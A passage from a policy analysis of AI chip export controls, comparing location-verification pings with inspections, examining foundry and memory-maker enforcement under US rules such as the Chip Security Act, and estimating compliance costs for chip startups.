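If inspectors visit at random times, averaging four visits a year, there is an 86 per cent chance that they have visited at least once since chips went missing six months ago. If the four dates are published, a smuggler only has to fill the racks with borrowed or dummy servers on those days.

This is a serious objection to announced audits, but not to performance-based rules in general. An audit counts as a mechanism under the Act, but the main clause still requires "reliable verification", so Commerce could refuse to accept visits on a fixed schedule. CSET's favourable assessment of physical inspections shouldn't decide whether a vendor's programme is acceptable, because a regulator has to judge the specific programme proposed, including how much notice it gives and whether inspectors challenge the chips or just read the labels.

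Somebody has to make those judgements, and experts already disagree about them. CSET rejects video inspections as insecure. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes them among its options, even though it acknowledges that owners could stage them or fake the footage with AI, because a method can be worth having if it makes evasion harder without ruling it out. Both positions are reasonable, but a vendor whose product depended on video would pass under IAPS's and fail under CSET's.

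BIS is not well equipped to judge compliance. IAPS describes the agency's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and doubts that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. Exporters could carry out the checks, but they have an obvious interest in the result. IAPS's third option is independent auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists. Until one does, a performance-based rule covering many vendors, methods and regions could easily produce more applications than BIS can examine properly.

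### The case for naming a design

A rule that prescribed a design would spare BIS much of that work. If every chip had to answer the same signed ping, one set of servers could check them all, and an inspector would only have to confirm that a chip ran approved firmware and replied correctly. A "verified location" would also mean much the same thing for an AMD chip as for an Nvidia chip, apart from differences in reply times.

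But somebody has to choose the design, and the obvious candidate is Nvidia's location software, which is already in customers' data centres. If Commerce copied it into a rule, AMD and the startups would have to imitate a competitor's product, and Nvidia would know about each change before they did. Caliptra would be a fairer starting point, though Nvidia is one of the four founders that control its direction.

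A legal mandate would also make a flaw in a shared design harder to remove. A vendor that found the flaw would have to keep shipping the mechanism until the government changed the rule. Any named design therefore belongs in a regulation, which BIS could change fairly quickly, because changing a statute would require Congress to act.

Even if pings are a sound design, a rule that required only pings could miss a shipment that disappeared on the way to its first data centre. IAPS notes that pings give little information before installation, while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. CSET also wants inspections as a follow-up to pings.

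Some of the bill's supporters stand to make money from the choice. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urged Congress in February to pass the bill and make location verification "a core element" of strategic controls. GeoComply sells location technology, and *Location verification for export controls* advertises its product for detecting chip smuggling. The company would probably earn more from a rule that favoured electronic checks than from one that vendors could satisfy with inspections. Its claims about feasibility deserve the same caution as the chip industry's claims to the contrary. CSET's preference for pings is better evidence, because CSET isn't selling a tracking service. In its cost simulations, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

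### Location, licensing and metering

For location verification, a combination of the two looks best. Commerce would publish numerical limits for accuracy and security, then name a ping protocol and a programme of unannounced inspections, either of which would count as meeting them. A startup could follow one of these without hiring lawyers to defend a method of its own. BIS would need to examine closely only the vendors that chose another method, which is more realistic for an agency of its size.

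Licensing is much less mature. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found in 2024 that software could handle location checks, but that remote locking or throttling would need new mechanisms on the chip. Ansari's 2026 review likewise says offline licensing still needs research and development. If a performance-based mandate required licensing now, vendors would have to stop a determined owner from bypassing it, which none is known to be able to do. A mandate that prescribed the design would put an untested lock in every chip, and a mistake in it could shut down honest customers' data centres. Pilot projects would be more useful than either mandate. If they succeed, a rule could prescribe the permit format and who may sign permits, while leaving each vendor to build its own lock and have a laboratory try to break it.

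Metering also needs hardware that vendors haven't built, and it needs a common unit even more than licensing needs a common permit. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. One vendor might count that as two operations and another as one. A training run counted as 1.5 × 10^26 operations on the first vendor's chips would then count as 0.75 × 10^26 on the second's, below the 10^26 threshold in the revoked White House order. A rule should therefore specify exactly what a meter counts and how it reports the total. For the counter itself, the rule should set only an error limit, and laboratories could test counters against it with workloads of known size. Regulators could agree on the unit now, and cloud companies could use it in their own reports on training runs long before any chip has a counter its owner can't alter.

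## Foundries, packagers and memory makers as points of enforcement

Under any mandate, somebody has to check that each vendor complies, and there are far fewer factories to check than vendors. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs), made the chips behind about 97 per cent of the AI computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside those chips. A government could therefore bind almost every vendor by telling a few suppliers which designs they may build. The United States already has a foundry rule to keep Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through front companies, but it largely exempts the well-known vendors, which a governance mandate would most need to bind.

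### Who makes the parts

TSMC's 97 per cent share is the combined share of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in Epoch AI's sales estimates, since TSMC makes the main accelerators for all four. Huawei has the other 3 per cent. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking revenue was lower, at about 70 per cent in mid-2025, while Samsung's was about 7 per cent. Those revenue figures include chips for phones and cars, so they are a poor guide to shares of accelerator production.

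Most accelerators also need advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base with thousands of very short connections. TSMC does most of this work. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, the largest outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), do some of the rest, and Intel and Samsung have their own packaging methods.

SK Hynix of South Korea made roughly 60 per cent of the world's HBM in mid-2025, and Samsung and the American company Micron made most of the rest. These shares can change within a year as each company qualifies a new generation of memory with Nvidia.

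| Accelerator | Foundry | Main memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 and Blackwell | TSMC | HBM |
| Google TPUs | TSMC | HBM |
| AMD MI325X | TSMC | HBM |
| Amazon Trainium2 | TSMC | HBM |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | TSMC | HBM |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | TSMC | HBM |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | Samsung | HBM |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC | Built into the wafer |
| Groq's first processor | GlobalFoundries | Built into the chip |
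| Tenstorrent Wormhole | GlobalFoundries | GDDR6, as in graphics cards |
| Huawei Ascend | SMIC, and earlier TSMC | HBM |

TSMC also makes custom chips, and Intel used it for Gaudi 3 despite having its own factories. A rule on memory makers would not cover Cerebras, Groq or Tenstorrent, but a rule on TSMC would cover Cerebras. The first Groq and Wormhole chips use neither TSMC nor HBM, but they come from a US foundry that the government could easily regulate.

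### What market shares say about leverage

A supplier's leverage depends on how quickly vendors could switch to another, as well as on its current market share. Moving a design from TSMC to Samsung means redoing much of the physical layout and testing it again, which typically takes more than a year, and Samsung would need spare capacity. Switching HBM suppliers is easier. If SK Hynix alone refused to supply uncertified designs, vendors would try to buy from Samsung and Micron, so its 60 per cent share would give it only modest leverage. If all three refused, vendors that needed HBM would have almost no other source.

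A rule with 97 per cent coverage may still not work for every purpose. Huawei sold 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would take about 100 days to sell the 145,000 needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The uncovered 3 per cent is therefore a serious gap in any agreement that has to limit training in China as well as the United States.

### The Sophgo case

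The American foundry rule is a response to a fraud. Alexandra Alper reports that TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, that were later found in Huawei's AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* identifies the processors as Ascend 910B accelerators. US sanctions barred Huawei from ordering such chips itself. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), quoting a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says Huawei obtained "millions" of dies (single pieces of silicon before packaging) this way in 2023 and 2024. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) says "potentially millions".

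This was probably a much bigger leak than smuggling. An Ascend 910B is about a third as fast as an H100, so two million dies would amount to some 650,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei could package them all and find enough memory. The estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024 was just over 100,000.

Location verification could not have exposed the Sophgo orders, because Huawei had no reason to put an American governance feature in its own design. Only the companies that made and packaged the dies could have stopped the orders.

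### How the foundry rule works

Before 2025, foundries mostly had to rely on warning signs. Under guidance from October 2023, they were expected to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 performance thresholds, and that a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

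The January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. It works in this order:

1. The foundry checks how it will make the chip. The rule applies to logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, or with non-planar transistors. Nearly all current accelerators qualify, as do many phone and car chips.
2. When a foundry or packager wants to ship such a chip, the rule presumes that it belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intended it for data centres.
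3. If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the presumption falls away and the designer's own classification stands.
4. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved OSAT can overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself and attesting that it has too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip.
5. If nobody can do that, the supplier must treat the chip as 3A090.a and get a licence wherever that classification requires one.

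BIS put 33 companies on its first list of approved designers. They include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Cerebras, along with many that don't make accelerators, such as Boeing. Approval means that TSMC can rely on Nvidia's statement of an H100's speed, but the chip is still subject to export controls.

Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers lower risk. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country from one of two groups that cooperate on export controls, which include South Korea. They can't be located in, or have an ultimate parent from, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They must give the foundry details about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry reports these details to BIS, along with the names and quantities of the chips it sold them.

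This status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, only a designer that has applied for approval keeps the status, and only for 180 days from the date it applied. BIS expected the extra time to allow about 20 more designers to be approved.

### The transistor and memory tests

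The foundry doesn't count transistors one by one. It multiplies the area of each die by the most transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, and adds up the dies in the package:

approximated transistor count = sum of (transistor density × die area)

Suppose the process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A package with one 250-square-millimetre die then counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the basic test's limit of 30 billion. A package with two such dies counts as 50 billion and fails. Splitting a design into two dies therefore doesn't help a customer who wants both in the same package.

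The transistor limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS gives no figure for 2028 in its explanation of the rule, though presumably 35 billion would still apply. The increase makes sense for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation, but it also favours accelerators that use other kinds of memory.

Groq's first processor shows how a chip covered by 3A090 can pass the transistor-count test. It has about 27 billion transistors, which is under even the basic limit. But it performs more than 725 trillion 8-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of at least 5,800, above the 4,800 threshold in 3A090. A foundry could truthfully attest to the transistor count of a similar chip from an unknown designer without knowing that 3A090 covers it. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI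 chip. That is probably true of most orders, but a front company would choose a design that passes the test.

### What changed in November 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. Its presumption determines only how a chip is classified. The worldwide licence requirement that gave the presumption force came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Tom's Hardware reports that officials dropped the foundry rule, but according to both Alper and a letter from Moolenaar, they dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

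The practical risk was that, if a shipment to Singapore needed no licence, a foundry could argue that it didn't matter whether the dies were in 3A090.a, and send them to an unapproved designer without the checks. According to material from the House Select Committee on China, many companies seem to have followed the stricter reading anyway. In June 2026, the Miami Herald reported, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS to deal with foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips. A month later Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised BIS head Jeffrey Kessler for not confirming that the agency was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

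The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and narrowed the ways past the foundry rule's presumption. As Morrison Foerster explain, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where they or their ultimate parents are. The Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026) gives the details. The two transistor-count attestations are no longer available if the designer is located in, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in:

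- a country in export-control groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which cover national-security, missile-technology and arms-embargo concerns and include China and Russia
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil

| Way past the presumption | What it takes | Available to those designers since November? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted designer | Approved or authorised status | Yes, if they qualify |
| Foundry's attestation | The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries, and the chip passes the transistor test | No |
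| Approved OSAT's attestation | One of 24 listed companies packages the chip, and it passes the same test | No |

In October, a Singaporean startup that designed a networking chip with 20 billion transistors could overcome the presumption by having TSMC package the chip and attest to the count. Now TSMC has to treat the chip as an AI accelerator unless BIS approves the startup. An Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company can't get that approval, because BIS won't approve a designer whose ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country. Taken literally, the change also covers a Chinese designer's car chip, however poor it would be at AI.

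According to ETNews, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting designs to stay under the limit. It should make that harder, but a front company in a country outside both lists can still use the attestations, and the change does not affect the approved vendors.

### Adding a governance mandate

To enforce a governance mandate, the rule would have to apply to the companies that BIS now trusts. BIS could make a certified governance feature a condition of approved status. It already reserves the power to revise, suspend or revoke a listing, and says it may impose reporting duties on approved designers. But it created the lists to identify companies that report their chips' performance honestly. Using them to dictate what goes into a chip would be a large enough change that Congress should expressly authorise it.

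The process could have four checks, starting with the design. A laboratory would examine the root of trust and issue a certificate containing a digital fingerprint of the final layout file. The foundry would make the masks (the stencils for printing the chip) only if the customer's file matched the fingerprint, so it would not have to understand the design. Late corrections to a layout are common, and each would change the fingerprint, so the laboratory would need a fast way to approve small changes.

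The next check comes at wafer test, when a machine probes each die to see whether it works before the wafer is cut. The same machine could make the die generate its secret key, read out only the matching public key, and enter that in a register with a serial number. This would be safer than having the factory create the secret key and copy it in, because the secret key would never leave the chip. Several of BIS's approved OSATs specialise in testing, so this step needn't take place at the foundry.

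The packager would then send each die a challenge to sign, check the response against the register, and reject any die that didn't match. It would also cancel the entries of dies it scrapped. This would prevent anyone from diverting supposedly faulty dies, provided the packager reports its scrap honestly.

Memory makers would supply HBM only for certified designs, and their records would give a separate check on the packager's:

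unregistered accelerators = (HBM stacks delivered − stacks scrapped or in storage) ÷ stacks per accelerator − accelerators registered

A Blackwell chip uses eight memory stacks. Suppose memory makers deliver 8 million stacks, the packager reports 400,000 as scrapped or in storage, and the register lists 900,000 accelerators. The remaining 7.6 million stacks should have gone into 950,000 accelerators, so 50,000 are missing from the register. Those would be equivalent to about 125,000 H100s, nearly enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The packager could hide 10,000 accelerators by overstating scrap by 1 per cent of deliveries.

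Parts of this already exist. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS's January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China requires exporters to certify that the sales won't take foundry capacity from American customers and to have an American laboratory test samples. A check on the root of trust could take place at the same point.

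Manufacturing checks could also reach chips that the Chip Security Act would miss, such as the TPUs that Google installs in its Iowa data centres. A rule on what TSMC may make would apply to TPUs before they left the factory. This wider coverage is the main attraction of manufacturing checks for limiting frontier training.

### What suppliers can and cannot check

Foundries have limited knowledge of their customers' chips. BIS found that contracts can forbid them from analysing confidential design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge even from the file. BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count as tests because suppliers can verify both.

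| Question | Who could answer it | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Which process made the chip? | Foundry | Immediately, from its own records |
| How many transistors are in the package? | Foundry and packager together | Well, if they share their figures |
| Does the package contain HBM? | Packager | Well |
| Does the layout match a certified design? | Foundry | Well, if the certificate includes a fingerprint |
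| How fast is the finished chip? | Designer or testing laboratory | Poorly from the layout alone |
| What firmware will it run next year? | Nobody in the factory | Not at all |
| Who will use it, where and for what? | Nobody in the factory | Only from the customer's word |

The last two rows show the limits of a manufacturing mandate. TSMC could confirm that every TPU contains a certified meter, but not that Google's later firmware will use it. Registering a chip at the factory also doesn't stop a smuggler from moving it to China six months later. Suppliers can ensure that a feature is in the silicon, but making sure it works afterwards still takes attestation, inspections or both.

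### False declarations and suppliers' incentives

Because front companies lie about who they are as well as what they are ordering, BIS has foundries complete a vetting form for authorised designers. Its questions cover the company's legitimacy, whether any party is on a government screening list, and warning signs such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If a "yes" remains unresolved, the foundry must investigate before it ships. These questions should catch careless front companies, but a well-prepared one will have a real office and a plausible product, and will pay an ordinary price.

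Foundries also profit from the orders they are supposed to question. Under US export law, the maximum civil fine for a violation is generally twice the value of the transaction. Let v be the value of an order, g the foundry's profit margin on it and p the probability that the government discovers a violation. A fine alone makes a suspicious order unprofitable when

2pv > gv, or p > g ÷ 2

With a margin of 60 per cent, roughly TSMC's gross margin, the probability of discovery has to exceed 30 per cent. This calculation leaves out prosecution, damage to the foundry's reputation and the possible loss of American equipment, all of which probably worry TSMC more than a fine.

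Suppliers also lose less money by refusing orders during a shortage. If a foundry's advanced lines are full, it can turn away a doubtful customer and sell the same wafers to another, giving up very little profit. The same is true of memory makers. The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026) described a global shortage of the HBM used in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips. Suppliers would have more reason to accept doubtful orders in a slump.

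A foundry would be more reluctant to refuse Nvidia, one of its largest customers, over a disputed certificate than to refuse an unknown startup, and Nvidia would know that. The government or an accredited laboratory should therefore decide whether a design passes, so that the foundry only has to check that the file it receives matches the approved design. Applying the same rule to every foundry would also help, since a foundry that enforced it alone would lose customers to its competitors.

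Smaller suppliers may bear more of the burden. ETNews reports concern that the November change will hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers, six of which are on BIS's list of 24. These companies had used the attestations to handle orders from small designers quickly, and some of those designers may now have no practical way to place an order.

### Whose consent the United States would need

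BIS can already regulate foreign factories through its foreign direct product rule, which puts chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment under US export law. Morrison Foerster says the November rule kept this power worldwide for advanced computing chips. The US government therefore doesn't strictly need Taiwan's permission to impose conditions on TSMC.

The United States would need Taiwan's cooperation to run the system well. American inspectors can't enter a factory in Hsinchu to watch a wafer test without permission, and Taiwanese law protects the trade secrets there. Taiwan would also want a say in who keeps the register of keys, since an error in it could stop shipments from TSMC, its most important company. South Korea's consent matters for memory because SK Hynix and Samsung together make most of the world's HBM. Both also have large memory factories in China,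 where Beijing could retaliate against them.

Moving production to the United States would simplify some of this. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, where American inspectors have clear authority. But a chip made, packaged and used in the United States may never trigger an export rule, so Congress would have to impose the duty on domestic manufacturing directly.

### How long the concentration will last

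Growth at Samsung or Intel would give vendors more choice but do little harm to a mandate, since Washington could bind those companies too. Growth in China is a bigger threat. SMIC already makes Huawei's accelerators, and the Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, may take over some of that work. Chinese companies are also developing their own HBM. Tighter allied limits on chipmaking equipment under the MATCH Act might slow both efforts.

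Ansari argues that the period in which a few manufacturers can enforce hardware rules is closing about as fast as engineers could develop the hardware. Ansari cites estimates that the most demanding features would not be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, even if work began in December 2026. Nobody knows whether China's foundries will still be far behind TSMC by then.

Registration could start much sooner than metering or licensing, because foundries and packagers could record the public keys of chips that already have them, such as the H100, without waiting for new silicon. Chips sold before a register opens will be much harder to add, because their owners would have to report them or let inspectors find them.

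## What compliance would cost a small chip designer

A startup would face many of the same compliance costs as Nvidia, with far fewer chips to spread them over. Location checks might cost around $10 million over five years if it did everything itself, or about half that if it could share servers with other vendors. The best-funded startups can afford this. A rule that required new hardware would be much more dangerous, because it could make a startup miss a generation of chips.

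### What the official estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version of the bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would cost BIS $12 million through 2031. The estimate assumes the agency would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees at $240,000 a year each.

The Congressional Budget Office also estimates that private costs would stay below $214 million a year. That figure covers only companies that handle advanced chips without needing a licence, and only what they would spend answering Commerce's requests for information. The office left out the cost of the chip security mechanisms themselves. It reasoned that exporters of these chips already need licences, and that a new condition on a licence doesn't legally count as a mandate.

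Huizenga's June text would have Commerce analyse those costs and develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms. It contains no exemption for small vendors or small volumes, though Commerce could create something similar by using its power to vary the mechanisms "by party".

### CSET's simulation

Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections. For each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

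This is strong evidence about the two methods if the real situation resembles one of the scenarios. It is weaker evidence about what a startup should do, because Feldgoise gave no separate result for small vendors. A ping network costs almost as much to run for 1,000 chips as for a million, while the cost of inspections depends mostly on the number of sites.

The cost of a server network depends heavily on its size. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a commentary critical of the Chip Security Act, gives CSET's range as 39 to 500 servers. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of about $25,000 a year per server. On those figures, the smallest network would cost about $975,000 a year. If an inspection cost $20,000 (an assumed figure), the same money would pay for 48 inspections, enough to visit 12 foreign sites four times a year. A startup with fewer sites would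 spend less on inspections than on its own network. If it could join a network that other vendors were already paying for, pings would probably cost it less than inspections.

Chips detected per dollar is also an awkward measure for a startup. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, and market shares suggest that nearly all of them were Nvidia's. If nobody is smuggling a startup's chips, neither method will detect any, however much the startup spends. Checking them is useful because it prevents smugglers from switching to them later.

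### Fixed costs and per-chip costs

If F is a vendor's fixed cost, N the number of chips it sells and c the extra cost of each chip, then

compliance cost per chip = F ÷ N + c

A hypothetical fixed compliance cost of $10 million would come to $1,000 a chip for a vendor that sells 10,000 chips and $2 a chip for one that sells 5 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 a chip, compliance would cost the smaller vendor about 3 per cent of the price and the larger vendor less than 0.01 per cent. For a startup that sells only 1,000 chips, it would cost $10,000 a chip, or a third of the price.

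The table shows one way to arrive at roughly $10 million. The estimate assumes that the chip already has a protected key and that the startup runs the smallest possible server network by itself.

| Fixed cost over five years | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware design | Ten engineers for six months, at an assumed $400,000 a year each | $2.0 million |
| Outside security review | Assumed | $0.3 million |
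| Certification | ABI Research's figure for FIPS 140-3 | $0.2 million |
| Verification service | 39 servers at $25,000 a year each | $4.9 million |
| Legal and compliance staff | Two people at the $240,000 a year assumed for BIS staff | $2.4 million |
| Total | | $9.8 million |

Servers make up half of this cost and are the least certain item. With 500 servers, the total would be about $67 million, or $6,700 per chip if spread over 10,000 chips. In its 2024 paper, IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But at $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years, so the IAPS estimate makes sense only with a much smaller network or much cheaper servers. AI Frontiers describes renting ordinary cloud servers, which could lower the cost.

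The extra cost per chip, c, includes registering keys at the factory, replacing faulty security parts and dealing with false alarms. Pings use very little data, so c should be low if the check works well. A startup with a small support team might still struggle if a bad firmware release made hundreds of compliant chips fail the check at once.

Cost per chip overstates the burden on wafer-scale designers. A $10 million compliance cost spread over 1,000 Cerebras wafers is $10,000 per wafer. Each wafer does the work of about 16 H100s, so this is about $625 per H100-equivalent.

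### Certification fees and waiting times

The June text doesn't require a security certificate, but Commerce could ask for one. Certification under FIPS 140-3, the US cryptography standard, can easily cost more than $200,000, according to ABI Research. The official fee is a small part of that, and laboratories and consultants account for most of the rest. NIST (2026) charges $16,000 to review a new product at Level 1 and $19,000 at Level 4, and may add up to $4,000 if the report is complex or poorly prepared. A later update costs $5,500, and some narrower changes cost $2,500.

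Delay would probably hurt a startup more than the fees. ABI Research describes a wait of nearly two years before a government review even begins, and NIST assigns a report to reviewers only after the laboratory has paid and "as resources become available". The queue may now be moving faster. Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic, a company that sells cryptographic software, submitted a product on 19 May 2026 and expects its certificate before the end of the year. The product already appears under "Review" in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*. But SafeLogic has a commercial reason to sound optimistic, and software is easier to evaluate than a new chip such as Nvidia's H100, which took about 29 months.

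A startup that began in January 2027 and took 18 to 30 months, the range ABI Research gives, would finish between July 2028 and July 2029. If a certificate requirement took effect with the Act's final rule at the end of 2027, the startup could not sell abroad for 6 to 18 months, while Nvidia could keep selling the H100.

### The cost of missing a chip generation

Transformer reports that a firmware change might take six months, compared with two to three years for a change to the chip's architecture. Nvidia has introduced a new generation roughly every two years, so a startup that had to redesign its chip could easily fall a generation behind.

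The loss from a delay depends on the sales the company expected. Suppose a startup planned to sell $300 million of chips a year at a gross margin of 50 per cent. A one-year delay would cost it $150 million in gross profit, 15 times the fixed cost in the earlier example. The startup might make some of those sales later, but customers who bought another company's chips in the meantime may not come back.

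The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't require new hardware, so a startup could probably avoid this loss, though its product might still be less convenient. R Street Institute notes that some export-controlled chips lack the secure enclave, a protected area for keys and data, that CSET's scheme would use to sign pings. CSET found that signing in ordinary software is the cheapest alternative and the least secure. A startup whose chip lacks an enclave would have to persuade Commerce to accept weaker signatures, pay for inspections, or wait for its next chip. A metering or licensing mandate would be far more disruptive, since nearly every vendor would need new hardware.

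### The startups and what they sell

Tenstorrent has a more complicated business than most chip designers. It says it will use the $1.5 billion from its Series E round to deploy its Galaxy servers, run openly available AI models for customers and develop the designs it licenses to other chipmakers (Evertiq, *AI chip startup Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion in Series E*, 2026). In June, Qualcomm was reportedly considering buying the company for $8 billion to $10 billion (Shilov, *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims*, 2026). Tenstorrent was still independent in October, when the funding round valued it at $6.2 billion (Dina, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*, 2026).

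AMD agreed to acquire Taalas, a much smaller company that turns individual AI models into custom chips. *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (Nichols, August 2026) reports that former AMD employees and Tenstorrent leaders founded the startup. AMD can spread the cost of compliance for Taalas's chips over its own sales. Takeovers like this solve the fixed-cost problem for the startup but leave fewer independent vendors.

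Cerebras, SambaNova, Etched and d-Matrix all entered 2026 as separate companies. Cerebras and SambaNova sell complete systems and rent out computing on their own machines. d-Matrix makes accelerator cards for running trained models, and Etched is developing chips for the type of model behind most chatbots. Startups rarely disclose how many chips they sell, and Epoch AI's sales estimates leave them out, so it is hard to tell which of the four are closer to 1,000 chips a year than to 10,000. The compliance cost per chip differs tenfold between those two volumes.

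Many of these chips are designed to run models rather than train them, so leaving them out of a rule on frontier training would matter less than leaving out the same amount of computing power in TPUs. It could still matter somewhat, because developers also run models to generate training data.

### Would a mandate entrench Nvidia?

Nvidia would start with a clear advantage because it already has location software in customers' data centres and a certificate for the H100. It could also easily absorb a fixed cost that would be serious for a startup. The industry's warning that location requirements could "come at too great a cost" is therefore more plausible for a startup than for Nvidia.

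Still, $10 million is less than 1 per cent of the money Tenstorrent has just raised. Buyers already accept differences in price and performance between vendors that are much larger than an extra $1,000 on a $30,000 chip. Nvidia also gained its lead without any mandate. The claim that complying with location checks alone would entrench Nvidia looks weak for a well-funded startup, but fairly strong for one that sells 1,000 chips a year.

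The smallest startups might stop exporting. If a vendor earns a gross profit of $15,000 on each chip, it has to export about 670 chips to recover a fixed cost of $10 million. A startup with a handful of foreign customers could reasonably decide that exporting isn't worth it, which would leave those customers to its larger rivals.

Supporters of a mandate answer that startups don't have to build everything themselves. A startup could use Caliptra, the free shared root of trust, or buy a security processor from a supplier. Semiconductor Engineering describes how such a processor could add authenticated location checks when a chip starts up. GeoComply offers location verification as a service. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, however, argues that tracking would need vast infrastructure. CSET's upper figure of 500 servers would be a lot for one startup,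 but not for an industry that sells millions of chips a year.

Sharing cuts some costs much more than others. A service that charges by the chip replaces the startup's largest fixed cost with a variable one, which is what a small vendor needs. A free root of trust saves design work, but the startup still has to connect it properly and have the finished chip tested. With either, the startup still has to pay lawyers. If only one company were approved to provide the service, it could charge what it liked. If that company were Nvidia, it could also learn where its rivals' customers were and how many chips each customer had.

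### Exemptions and subsidies

Each way of helping small vendors creates an opportunity for somebody else.

| Remedy | What it saves a startup | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Volume threshold | All compliance costs until sales grow | Buyers collect untracked chips from several exempt vendors, or a vendor splits into several companies |
| Delayed deadline | A rushed redesign | Smugglers stock up before the deadline, and those chips may never be trackable |
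| Subsidised testing | Laboratory and consultancy fees | A vendor certifies one firmware version and ships another |
| Free reference design | Much of the design work | A vendor connects the design badly but advertises its security |
| Hosted-only exemption | Location checks on chips the vendor keeps | The vendor later sells the chips, or rents them to a disguised customer |

Quantities that each fall below a volume threshold can still add up to a large amount of computing power. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a US licence exception that let each firm in certain countries receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, worth $42.5 million, with no limit for the country as a whole. It calls this a major gap. A buyer with 86 shell companies could have collected the 145,000 H100-equivalents needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A threshold for vendors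 would have a similar weakness. If ten exempt vendors each sold 5,000 H100-equivalents abroad, a third of the computing power for such a run would be untracked, although combining ten different designs in one cluster would be difficult.

Any threshold should be based on computing power, since 1,700 Cerebras wafers would provide about as much of it as 27,000 H100s. It should also combine the sales of companies under common ownership.

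Delaying the deadline is the least attractive option for a startup whose chips have no protected key. If it sold 25,000 chips a year during a two-year delay, it would put 50,000 chips into use, and no firmware update could make them secure. A better delay would require the key from the start and give small vendors more time to set up the checks.

A hosted-only exemption has to apply to individual chips, because companies such as Tenstorrent host some chips and sell others. The June text already comes close to this for American companies, which could use written attestations for chips that stay under their control. Licensed designs are more difficult, because a small company that builds a chip from Tenstorrent's design may become the vendor responsible for it without having Tenstorrent's money or security engineers.

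A server network run by an independent body for every vendor would probably be the best help for small designers if the aim is to catch diverted exports. It would halve the fixed cost in the earlier example without exempting any chips. A startup with little computing power abroad could accept unannounced inspections instead. The network would cost roughly $1 million to $12.5 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to spend $2.4 million a year on extra staff, so Congress would have to fund the network separately or charge vendors a fee per chip.

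## Bringing in designers outside the United States

Some of the designers that might share a server network are in Seoul, Tokyo or Paris. None is a major supplier at frontier scale yet. American export law already covers most of the fast chips they could sell, because the factories that make those chips use American equipment, so Washington has the power to bind these designers. It still needs their governments' cooperation, since American officials can't enter a data centre in Seoul on their own authority. Those governments have little reason to accept a verification system that Washington alone controls.

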